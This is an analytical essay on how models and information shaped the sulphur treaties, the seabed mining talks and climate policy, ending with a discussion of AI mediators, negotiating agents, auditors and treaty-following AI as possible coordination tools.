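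Both plans protect the forest. Preventing a tonne of pollution is cheaper in Y, but so little of Y's pollution reaches the forest that keeping a tonne off the forest costs €10,000 in Y, compared with €5,000 in X. The cheaper plan costs €20 million less overall but €20 million more for X. X would therefore prefer the equal cut unless Y compensated it, and the sulphur treaties had no system for such payments.

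### What governments signed in Oslo

In 1992 negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several possible treaties. They were most interested in "60% gap closure", a plan to cut the excess of acid over critical loads by 60%. *Case Study* (Selin 2013), a set of lecture slides, compares this plan with the alternatives and with the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994.

| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Yearly cost (billion German marks) | Area of ecosystems protected |
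|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Equal cut of 60% | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| 60% gap closure | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Oslo Protocol | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology | 83% | 82 | 97% |

The protocol cost 3 billion marks a year more than the model's gap-closure plan and left 10% of ecosystems unprotected instead of 7%. Hordijk and Amann write that the plan became the basis of the protocol "with minor alterations", but these differences were not so minor. The protocol was still better than an equal cut, since it protected more land for 5 billion marks a year less.

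The wide differences between national targets also show the model's influence. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% between 1980 and 2000, while Greece did not have to make any cut by 2000. Britain accepted a cut of 80% but had until 2010 to make it. Governments rarely accept such unequal duties, and it is hard to see how they would have reached these numbers without a model.

It is less clear whether the treaty made governments do much more than they would have done anyway. The protocol's cut was almost twice the size of the one in countries' existing plans, though governments may have kept those plans modest while they were bargaining. *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction* (Finus and Tjotta, 2003) compared the targets with estimates of what each country would have done purely for its own benefit and of what would have been best for all of them. It concluded that the protocol was "not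 the great leap forward". Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% over about 20 years, but part of that came from closing old factories in eastern Europe and switching from coal to gas.

### Gothenburg, and a weaker revision

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 covered four pollutants and three problems: acid rain, ground-level ozone (which harms people and crops) and excess nitrogen in soil and water. One pollutant can contribute to several of these problems, so nobody could work out an efficient set of cuts by hand. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that governments could not have negotiated the agreement without a model like RAINS. That is probably true of an agreement this complicated, but governments could have made simpler ones without a model.

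In January 1999 the negotiators chose one of the model's plans, G5/2, as their guide. They added that it did not bind them to its level of ambition or its limits, according to UNECE (1999), a paper from the UN body that oversees the treaties. In a foreword to *Integrated Assessment Modelling for the Protocol to Abate Acidification* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1999), a Dutch official wrote that many countries accepted only limits weaker than those they had envisaged when they agreed on the common goal.

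The gap was wide when governments revised the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012. IIASA had by then replaced RAINS with a more advanced model, GAINS. In *Environmental Improvements of the 2012 Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol*, Amann, Bertok and colleagues (2012) compared the new commitments with the model's middle plan and with the cuts it projected from laws already in force. These are the results for the 27 countries then in the EU, given as cuts between 2005 and 2020.

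| Pollutant | Agreed cut | Expected from existing laws | Model's middle plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 42% | 50% | 54% |
| Fine particles | 22% | 34% | 42% |
| Ammonia | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 28% | 36% | 42% |

For every pollutant except ammonia, the EU's members promised smaller cuts than the model predicted their existing laws would achieve. Some may have left themselves a margin for error or disagreed with the model's forecasts of energy use. For ammonia, which comes mostly from farms, the agreed cut was only a quarter of the one in the model's plan. A better model did not bring governments closer to its solution, perhaps because they had already made many of the cheaper cuts.

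### Why negotiators trusted RAINS

Selin says RAINS was credible because governments supplied the data, the modellers worked within the treaty's own institutions and kept in close contact with officials, and negotiators could compare the model with two others. Hordijk and Amann add that scientific bodies in both eastern and western Europe funded IIASA, so neither side in the Cold War could easily dismiss its work as the other's propaganda. Modellers went through the data with each country before using it.

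Negotiators using RAINS also didn't have to put a price on a dead forest, because they chose a level of protection and the model calculated the cheapest way to reach it. According to *Separating analysis from politics*, critical loads involved many of the same uncertainties and political choices as cost-benefit analysis, but policymakers saw them as more reliable and less dependent on values. Somebody still had to decide how much damage counted as significant and how much land to leave unprotected.

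### Royalties for mines that did not exist

Lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's territory. At a UN conference on the law of the sea that ran from 1973 to 1982, governments planned an international authority to license mining and share some of the revenue, especially with poorer countries. They disagreed about how much companies should pay. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so each side could choose the profit forecast that suited its demands.

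In 1978, J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a financial model of a seabed mine. It calculated the company's rate of return from metal prices, payments to the authority, and the costs of ships, equipment and processing. Religious groups hosted sessions away from the conference where delegates could learn about the model. According to Parson, the model reduced the delegates' disagreement to a few specific uncertainties and improved the atmosphere of the talks.

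A model can also help a negotiator back down. Sebenius (1981) observes in *The computer as mediator* that it lets adversaries be "convinced" to leave a fixed position without "conceding" to the other side. Dropping a demand under pressure makes a delegate look weak, but a delegate who has seen that no company would open a mine on those terms can say that the facts have changed.

By 1980 the negotiators had settled on two options. A company could pay a charge of 5% of the value of its metals, rising to 12% in later years. Or it could pay a smaller charge plus a share of its profits, rising from 35% to 70% with the mine's profitability.

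Two sides that disagree about a mine's future profits can still reach a deal if the payment is a share of those profits. Suppose a company expects a mine to earn $50 million a year, while poorer countries expect $200 million. A fixed annual fee of $40 million would take most of the profit the company expects, so the company would refuse. With a 35% share, the company expects to pay $17.5 million and the poorer countries expect to receive $70 million, so both may accept. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius considered these differences in forecasts, as well as differences in how much risk each side would accept.

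### What became of the seabed deal

Despite the agreement on payments, the United States voted against the finished treaty in 1982. President Reagan had ordered a review after taking office in 1981, and his government objected to the authority's powers, to limits on metal production and to a duty to sell mining technology. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, covers the financial bargain and the American rejection. He had already warned in his 1981 article that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

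Other industrial countries also had doubts, and metal prices had fallen, so seabed mining no longer looked like a source of quick profits. In July 1994, before any company had mined under the existing rules, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote them. It dropped the production limits and the duty to sell technology. It also replaced the detailed royalties and profit shares, which the MIT model had helped to settle, with general principles, such as keeping payments in line with those for mining on land.

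The revision brought in most of the countries that had stayed out, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty. By June 2005 the seabed authority had 148 members, and *Mineral Resources of Stateless Space* calls the United States "the most notable non-member". In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law rather than under the treaty.

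### The cases beside climate

| | Ozone | Acid rain in Europe | Seabed mining | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the interests | CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's sales | Large power and industrial companies, which could keep operating with filters | No working industry, only hopes of profit | Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| Substitutes | Within reach by 1986 | Filters, low-sulphur coal and gas | Mines on land | Few and expensive in the 1990s, cheaper now for electricity |
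| Number of parties | More than 60 at the Montreal meeting | About 30 | About 150 | 198 |
| Penalties | Limits on trade with non-members | None | Loss of a licence, but no hold over non-members | None for missing a Paris target |
| Transfers | A fund from 1990, tied to projects that cut use | Almost none | A share of mining revenue for poorer countries | Large promises, mostly separate from binding limits |
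| When the model arrived | Cost-benefit study in 1987, after the US had banned most CFC sprays | After the first treaty in 1985, but before Oslo | Before anyone had mined | Negotiators had C-ROADS by 2009, long after fossil fuels were entrenched |

A country that limited sulphur could usually keep its power stations and add equipment to them, and a factory that gave up CFCs could still make refrigerators. But a coal mine has nothing else to sell under a strict climate treaty, which is one reason the fossil fuel industry lobbied much harder.

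Parson also argues that a modeller can act as an impartial adviser when opponents accept the same model and disagree only about its inputs. But economists working on climate disagreed about the structure of the models as well. In the talks before the 1992 convention, only the US delegation made substantial use of economic modelling, citing very high cost estimates to argue against any limits.

Even a shared model may only shift the argument to another question. Supporters and opponents of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, accepted the same economic model. Parson recounts that when the opponents found they could not win on cost, they switched to safety, which the model did not cover. The conclusion about cost that both sides had accepted later proved wrong, because coal became much cheaper than either had expected.

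The three treaties are a poor sample for judging how often models work, because people remember them for their success. They prove that a trusted model can help governments divide up a burden or find terms that suit both sides, but not that the model was necessary, since governments agreed on the first sulphur cuts without one. The table lists more favourable conditions than there are cases, so the treaties also cannot show which conditions mattered most. A fair test would include negotiations that failed although the parties had a good model, such as Copenhagen, where both the United States and China were using C-ROADS.

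## How far climate policy has succeeded, and why

The Copenhagen talks failed, but climate policy as a whole has achieved a good deal. The policies in force in 2015, before the Paris conference, pointed to nearly 4°C of warming by 2100, while those in force in 2026 point to less than 3°C. Governments made this progress without a treaty that obliges anyone to burn less fuel.

### Projected warming in 2015 and 2026

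UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, a research project, publish the best-known projections. UNEP gives the warming that the world has at least a 66% chance of staying below. The tracker gives a middle estimate, which is usually a little lower. Both keep policies in force apart from pledges, and add a hopeful case in which governments also meet their net zero targets. (A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.)

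| Projected warming by 2100 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in force, UNEP | About 4°C | 2.8°C |
| Policies in force, Climate Action Tracker | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges, UNEP | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Pledges, Climate Action Tracker | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and net zero targets, UNEP | | 2.1°C |
| Pledges and net zero targets, Climate Action Tracker | | 1.9–2.1°C |

The 2026 figures come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) and Joeri Rogelj, who co-wrote UNEP's report. UNEP's figures for 2015 are less firm. GreentechLead's *UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives about 4°C for the period before Paris, which roughly fits the 1°C fall in Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025,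 Key Messages* (2025) gives 3–3.5°C without specifying whether the range is for policies or pledges, but it matches UNEP's estimate for the pledges at the time.

Under the damage formula in DICE, warming of 4°C costs the world 5.5% of its output each year and warming of 2.8°C costs 2.7%, so a fall from 4°C to 2.8°C would prevent about half the damage.

Greenhouse gas emissions have also grown more slowly. They rose by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2016 and by 0.8% a year over the past decade, according to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). At the old rate, they would have reached about 63 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. Some of the slowdown probably came from the pandemic and slower growth in China rather than from policy.

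The case for success has weak points. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. The tracker's projection for policies in force is no lower than it was in 2021, and part of the earlier fall came from correcting old forecasts that assumed too much coal. UNEP attributed a third of the 0.3°C improvement it reported in 2025 to changes in method. Rogelj writes that the 2026 outlook is worse than the previous year's, mainly because the United States has reversed its policies.

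By the tracker's figures, pledges have hardly changed in 11 years, while policies have caught up with what governments pledged in 2015. Either governments acted because of their pledges, or they pledged roughly what they were going to do anyway.

### How subsidies created their own supporters

Clean energy became cheap much faster than most people expected. These are the International Renewable Energy Agency's (IRENA) world averages for new projects, in 2024 dollars.

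| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 90% |
| Onshore wind power, per kilowatt-hour | 11.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 70% |
| Battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 | 93% |

The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total solar capacity has doubled. Capacity doubled about ten times between 2000 and 2022, which at that rate implies a fall of about 89% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Actual prices fell somewhat further. This decline depended on someone buying the early panels while they were still expensive.

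Subsidies solved this problem and also changed the politics, in a loop:

1. A government guarantees a high price for clean power, so companies build more of it.
2. As they build more, the cost falls.
3. The manufacturers, installers and owners now have income to protect, and they lobby to keep the policy.
4. The lower cost makes the next policy cheaper, both at home and abroad.

Germany began the loop with a 1990 law that made utilities buy renewable power at a fixed price. In 1997 the government tried to reduce the payments. Metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmentalists in a protest in Bonn, and the plan narrowly failed. A stronger law in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels about 51 cents a kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. By 2010 Germany was installing over 40% of the world's new solar capacity.

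Other countries got much of the benefit of Germany's subsidies. German households paid for them through a surcharge, which exceeded 6 cents a kilowatt-hour by 2014. Chinese manufacturers, who exported nearly all their panels in 2010, undercut their German rivals. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest solar cell maker, became insolvent in 2012. Renewable power kept its supporters in Germany anyway, because installers and panel owners still depended on it.

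China's government gave its solar manufacturers a home market in 2011 by introducing a guaranteed price for solar power, just as European governments were cutting theirs. China installed about 0.5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and 277 gigawatts in 2024. It makes over 80% of the world's panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that clean energy produced about a tenth of China's GDP in 2024. This gives China's government its own reasons to want other countries to cut emissions.

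Cheaper technology also reduces the incentive to free-ride. Each of the ten identical countries refuses to spend $5 billion on a cut that brings it $1 billion of benefit. If the cost falls by more than 80%, each country gains by cutting emissions whatever the others do, so none needs a treaty. The cost of solar power has fallen by more than 80%, but low-emission alternatives for steel, aviation and cattle have not become cheaper on a similar scale.

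The new interests do not always outweigh the old ones. China began building 94.5 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, the most in nearly a decade, so its coal and solar industries are growing side by side. The US Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, and most of the factory investment that followed went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. That summer, nearly all of them voted for a law that ended many of the credits early.

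### Dividing the credit

Policy deserves part of the credit for the progress that technology has brought, because it did much to make the technology cheap. The cost of solar panels fell 97% between 1980 and 2012. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak and colleagues attributed about 60% of that fall to companies' own research, larger factories and experience, all of which depend on a growing market. For most of that period, solar power had a large market only where governments supported it.

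National laws have the best-documented effect on emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries over 1999–2016 in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020) and estimated that climate laws had lowered the world's CO2 emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, about a sixth of that year's total. Countries that pass many climate laws may differ in other ways that also reduce emissions, so the true effect could be smaller. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues used a stricter test in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They looked for sudden drops in emissions that coincided with any of about 1,500 policies, and found only 63 large successes, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Their method misses policies that work gradually, such as subsidies for solar power.

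The effect of treaties is smaller or harder to detect. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto targets cut domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries that accepted them. But those countries also imported more goods whose production released CO2 elsewhere, so the emissions from what they consumed did not fall.

Researchers have no good way to measure what the Paris Agreement achieved, because almost every country joined at about the same time, leaving too few non-members for comparison. Studies usually estimate what would happen if governments kept their promises. *Global economic and environmental outcomes of the Paris Agreement* (2020), by Weifeng Liu and colleagues, estimates that meeting the first pledges would reduce emissions well below what they would otherwise have been, but would not bring the world's CO2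 emissions below their 2015 level. Some governments would have done as much without the pledges, so this estimate doesn't isolate the agreement's effect.

Many pledges require very little. Rogelj writes that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically promised less than current trends would deliver. Fickling (2025), a newspaper columnist, makes the same complaint about China, Russia and Indonesia, whose plans would let them increase emissions substantially and still claim success.

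National policy therefore deserves most of the credit, including much of the credit for cheap technology. The treaties probably helped by giving governments a common date and a reason to publish a plan. Kyoto also gave the EU a reason to start its carbon market. Nobody has shown whether Paris caused more than a small part of the fall in projected warming.

### What governments took from the models

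Scientists changed what governments were aiming for. The 1992 convention set the goal of stabilising the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, which does not make it obvious that emissions have to end. In 2009 several research groups showed that warming depends mostly on the total CO2 people have ever emitted, which implies that CO2 emissions have to end for warming to stop. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, five years of emissions at today's level add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

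Each temperature limit therefore has a carbon budget, the total CO2 the world can still emit before warming exceeds the limit. Once the world has used up the budget, net emissions have to be zero. Governments took up this idea after the IPCC reported in 2018 that keeping warming to 1.5°C would mean reaching net zero CO2 around 2050. Britain wrote a 2050 net zero target into law the following year. By late 2025, net zero pledges covered about 70% of the world's emissions.

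The 1.5°C goal came partly from science and partly from politics. Low-lying island states had demanded it for years, and before Paris, a review by scientists and officials supported them by concluding that 2°C was not a safe limit. *Notes from the other existential risk* credits such targets with focusing attention and giving campaigners a standard to hold governments to. But many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which was never the scientists' view.

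Judges have used the carbon budget too. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional, because it would let Germany use up most of its share of the budget by 2030 and leave younger people to face drastic restrictions. The government then raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved its net zero date from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had not set a national carbon budget. The Swiss parliament replied that Switzerland was already doing enough.

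The economic models were much less useful on the cost of clean energy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues checked 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models. On average, the modellers expected the cost of solar power to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none expected as much as 6%. It fell by 15% a year, which over ten years meant a fall of 80% rather than 23%. German politicians turned out to be right to pay for expensive solar panels, even though they had no forecast that could have justified the cost.

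Setting a goal also made it possible to measure how far governments fall short. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of emissions, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. (Friedlingstein's estimate of 170 billion would last about four.) UNEP has measured the gap between pledges and goals in 17 reports. Steig, Lövbrand and colleagues (2026), in *The Show Must Go On?*, argue that these measurements now help justify the Paris system, because they imply that the next round of pledges can close the gap. Only 64 of 196 countries had submitted their latest pledges by an extended deadline in September 2025.

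### What the science of 1990 could have supported

If climate research had stopped in 1990, governments would probably still have signed the 1992 convention, because they signed it on roughly the evidence of 1990. They might also have agreed on something like Kyoto, since the science of 1995 was only a little firmer than that of 1990.

The feedback loop that made solar power cheap could also have started without concern about the climate. Germany passed its first renewable power law in the same year as the first IPCC report, but one of the law's sponsors was a Bavarian conservative who wanted to help the owners of small hydroelectric plants. China supported its solar industry to increase exports, improve energy security and reduce air pollution, as well as to protect the climate.

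Without later research, governments would probably not have a 1.5°C goal, carbon budgets or a date for net zero, and the German court would have had little to base its ruling on. Fewer countries might have joined the Paris Agreement. Nobody can test any of this, but the later research seems to have contributed more to the goals than to the cheap solar panels that made them easier to pursue.

### An electricity pledge from 80 countries

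Governments that could not reach agreement at the formal talks have increasingly made arrangements with other willing governments. For example, Steig and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands held the first international conference on moving away from fossil fuels, in Santa Marta, Colombia.

The largest such arrangement in Antalya was a pledge by about 80 countries to raise electricity's share of final energy (the energy people and businesses use) from about 23% to 35% by 2035. Carbon Brief traces the target to an IRENA report published that May, so analysts' work became an international goal within six months.

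Current policies would bring electricity's share to only 28% by 2035, short of the 35% goal, according to International Energy Agency figures in Joule Post's *COP31 35-by-35 Pledge Aims for 35% Electricity by 2035* (2026). To reach 35%, the share would have to rise four times as fast as it has since 2010. The agency will track progress. The organisers also announced a finance coalition and an IRENA programme for power grids. Five countries backed a separate declaration to double the number of homes with solar power to 300 million by 2030.

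The pledge avoids a fight with many who would lose from a stricter deal. It is voluntary, and a country can make progress towards it by running electric cars on coal power. It appeals to companies that sell cars, cables and heat pumps, and it doesn't need oil exporters' consent. Fickling takes the exporters' growing resistance at the talks as a sign that the energy transition is succeeding. This may be partly right, but Saudi Arabia was already obstructing the talks in the 1990s, before solar power was a threat to anyone.

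Information shaped the goals of climate policy and many of the policies themselves, which is a real achievement, but it did not by itself overcome opposition from the people who stood to lose. Governments made more headway by helping a cheaper competitor grow or by paying those people. Germany needed both. Renewables supplied about 45% of its electricity by 2020, but when parliament voted that year to close the coal plants by 2038, it also promised €4.35 billion to the companies that burned brown coal and up to €40 billion to the coal regions.

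## What AI coordination tools could and could not have changed in the climate talks

Germany paid its coal companies and coal regions to accept closure. Governments have rarely made such deals with one another, and some researchers think AI could make them much easier to find and enforce. In its strongest form, their argument is that many conflicts continue only because bargaining is slow, being honest about one's position is risky, and promises are hard to trust. If AI systems removed those obstacles, rivals could reach deals that climate negotiators were never able to make.

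Several authors each make part of the case for AI coordination tools. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools for mediating, negotiating, settling disputes and checking compliance. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds forecasting and fact-checking. It lists the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists among the mistakes that show why people need such tools. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could make bargaining so easy that people would settle many disputes without regulators. A more speculative argument on AI forums is that AIs could enforce agreements between rival states, which have always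 lacked an enforcer.

None of these authors argues that governments can safely wait. 80,000 Hours warns that people who wait for good tools might get them only after AI has matched human abilities, which could be too late to avoid a catastrophe. Forethought wants work to start early, partly because people need time to learn to trust the tools. Even if the forum argument is right, one state might gain a decisive lead before anyone makes a deal.

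### Better forecasts and faster drafts

An AI forecasting tool would estimate each policy's effects, and an AI fact-checker would help settle disputes about the evidence. Climate negotiators already had good forecasts of warming and could test proposals quickly with C-ROADS, so making either more accurate would have changed little.

A better forecast of costs might have helped more. A government that had foreseen at Copenhagen how cheap solar power would become might have promised bigger cuts. But solar power became cheap largely because governments bought it, so the forecaster would have had to predict their policies too. Coal companies would also have learned from the same forecast that they faced a new competitor.

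Governments can also delay a forecast that scientists are ready to make. In Antalya, they disagreed over the timing of the next major IPCC assessment, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). AI could help scientists write that assessment faster, but governments would still decide when to receive it.

AI may be more useful for finding a text that everyone can accept. Forethought describes a mediator that interviews 3 to 300 people in private, maps where they agree, proposes a text and revises it in response to their objections. Forethought considers this fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for divided groups. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, British participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants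 were members of the public who had little to lose by endorsing a statement.

Negotiators in Antalya could have used help with drafting. Carbon Brief calls the conference the longest COP in history, and near the end negotiators went more than two days without seeing a new text. An AI mediator could have tested hundreds of drafts on all the delegations in that time.

Whether any draft would have passed depends on why the talks collapsed. If the Turkish officials are right that trade was the sticking point, a mediator might have found a compromise. If the oil exporters would not accept any mention of fossil fuels, and the EU would not accept a text without one, no compromise was possible. Even if the parties had agreed, the pact would not have bound anyone to burn less fuel.

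### Agents that haggle for their owners

AI agents could negotiate for people instead of helping them negotiate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which the AI company had its model Claude trade belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees met to swap the goods.

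Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it secretly gave some people a weaker model. When selling the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and when buying, it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38. The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06.

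Agents like these could help poor countries, whose small delegations cannot follow every meeting at a COP. An agent could read every draft overnight and flag the clauses that matter to its country. But if rich countries had better agents, poor countries might get worse deals without realising it.

More capable negotiators would not have produced a binding deal at Copenhagen. President Obama could not promise what the Senate would reject, and an AI agent with the same instructions could not have promised more. The employees in Project Deal had little reason to break a deal, because they worked in the same office, had volunteered, and were trading small items with $100 that Anthropic had given them.

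Some deals would fail even with perfect negotiators. Suppose a country would close a coal mine for $10 billion, and other countries would together pay up to $12 billion. If the first country insists on $14 billion, hoping for a better price, the talks may collapse even though both sides could have gained. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and either can walk away, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

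The theorem applies to AI mediators too, and Forethought acknowledges that parties will sometimes gain by misleading them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining problems might persist even between superintelligent agents that faithfully serve their owners. A mediator could get around the theorem if it could check each side's true limit, but the parties would have to let it see their secrets.

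### An auditor that deletes what it has seen

For this kind of problem, Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would let one party learn whether another kept its promise without learning its secrets. The two parties would first agree on the questions the auditor should answer. It would then examine all of the second party's data and report its answers to both, along with how confident it is that nobody misled it. The operators would then delete the data from its servers.

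Secrecy caused trouble in the climate talks. At Copenhagen, the United States wanted international checks on China's emissions cuts, and China objected that such checks would infringe its sovereignty. The accord instead provided for "international consultations and analysis" that would respect sovereignty. A confidential auditor might have made stricter checks acceptable.

But secrecy was not the main obstacle, because countries buy and tax fossil fuels openly enough for outsiders to estimate roughly how much each one burns. Canada left Kyoto after publishing figures that showed it was missing its target. An agreement on AI would depend much more on confidential checks, because a government or company would have to prove what it was doing with its chips and software without revealing the details of its work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, points out that the fear of exposing secrets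 has undermined several arms control agreements.

The technology is not ready for such checks. Forethought thinks the most useful versions may need to be extremely reliable. A government could feed the auditor invented records, so one of the first prototypes Forethought suggests is a system meant to detect whether its surroundings are real or faked.

Governments already use AI for simpler monitoring. UNEP's methane alerts rely on it, though most recipients ignore them. *Chinese AI tools support emissions monitoring and climate resilience* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China brought AI tools to Antalya for tracking emissions, warning of disasters and managing clean energy. allAfrica reports that a pledge there to make AI itself more sustainable attracted 80 endorsements while negotiators were deadlocked over finance and fossil fuels.

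### The $85 trillion coal bargain

Krier's argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1960 that people could settle many disputes over pollution by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory earns $60,000 a year from an activity whose pollution costs its neighbours $100,000. If they pay it $80,000 to stop, each side is $20,000 better off.

Bargaining is usually too expensive for this, because someone has to find everyone affected, agree on a price and enforce the deal. Obadia (2026), in a plan for a British government research programme, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by a group of economists, predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically in digital markets. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's AI agent pays residents a fee so the truck can use their street, or takes another route if that is cheaper.

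*The Great Carbon Arbitrage* (Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis, 2022) applied Coase's idea to the world's coal by estimating what the world would gain from replacing it with renewable energy and compensating the coal companies.

| | |
|---|---|
| CO2 emissions avoided | 1,425 billion tonnes |
| Benefit per tonne | $80 |
| Total benefit | $114 trillion |
| Cost of new energy supply and compensation | $29 trillion |
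| Net gain | $85 trillion |

The paper also puts the benefits at "over $104 trillion", which would leave a gain of about $75 trillion. The cost does not include compensation for workers, which the same economists expect to be small compared with the gain (*A Coasian bargain climate financing to phase out coal*).

Adrian and colleagues find it "astonishing" that nobody has struck this bargain, and suggest that governments may not know how much they would gain. If that were the only reason, publishing an estimate of the gain should have helped, but two years later the world mined a record amount of coal. Governments may not have believed the estimate, though they would have had good reasons to hesitate even if they did.

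In the ten-country example, the deal would cost the coal seller $15 billion and gain each of the other nine countries $5 billion. If the nine each paid the coal seller $2 billion, every country would come out $3 billion ahead. An AI system could find this deal in a second, but three problems could still stop it.

**Each country would rather let the others pay.** If one of the nine refuses, the other eight would still gain by paying $2.25 billion each, and the one that refused would benefit without paying. In 2000 the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed that Coase's result can fail even when bargaining is free, because people can stay out of the bargain and still enjoy its benefits.

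Adrian and colleagues estimate that replacing coal would cost between $500 billion and $2 trillion a year, with up to $3 trillion a year early on. They argue that private investors could provide most of this if governments put in $50 billion to $200 billion a year to reduce the risk. This public share is closer to what rich countries have already promised in climate finance, but they were two years late in reaching the first $100 billion.

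**The seller may not trust the buyers to keep paying.** Suppose the nine buyers pay $18 billion in equal instalments over 20 years, and each year there is a 5% chance that they stop for good. Ignoring interest, the seller can expect only about $11 billion, less than the $15 billion it needs. It would accept only if it thought the yearly risk was below about 1.8%.

The buyers could remove that risk by paying the full $18 billion into escrow, an account that a third party holds until both sides have kept their word. Krier suggests automated escrow for deals between agents. People used escrow long before AI, and climate negotiators could have used it too, but too few governments were willing to put the money in.

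**A country can gain by holding out.** The deal produces a total gain of $30 billion. If every country has to agree, as at a COP, any of them can threaten to block the deal unless it gets a larger share. If two countries each demand $16 billion, their demands add up to $32 billion, which is more than the total gain.

In one of Krier's answers to this problem, homeowners facing a new development privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these amounts into a single offer at a common price. Krier says that exaggerating would not increase anyone's payment. That may be true if the developer can go ahead without a few of the owners. But if every owner has to agree, the common price must satisfy the owner who asks for the most, so exaggerating can increase the payment.

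Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, and make anyone who vetoes a project compensate those who lose out as a result. A government could impose such rules on its residents, but no one could impose them on a state like Saudi Arabia. Krier's proposal is mainly for disputes within a country and relies on the state to enforce contracts. Krier says only that agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

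Adrian and colleagues expect worldwide bargaining to break down too, and recommend deals with one country at a time. Governments tried this in 2021, when the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU offered South Africa $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal. Only about 4% of the offer was grants, and most of the rest was loans. The United States withdrew in March 2025, along with more than $1 billion it had promised, so a coal country has good reason to worry that a 20-year promise won't be kept.

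### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI might make such promises more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. If two governments use only such agents, each can expect the other's agents to refuse orders to cheat, which reduces the need for intrusive inspections. The article suggests that this could make promises to share future benefits "nearly irrevocable", which is what the coal seller needs.

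The forum argument also concerns enforcement. Two rival countries might both gain by disarming, but each fears that the other will cheat, and countries have never trusted a world institution with enough power to punish cheating. They might trust an AI system with that power if they could verify that it would always follow agreed rules.

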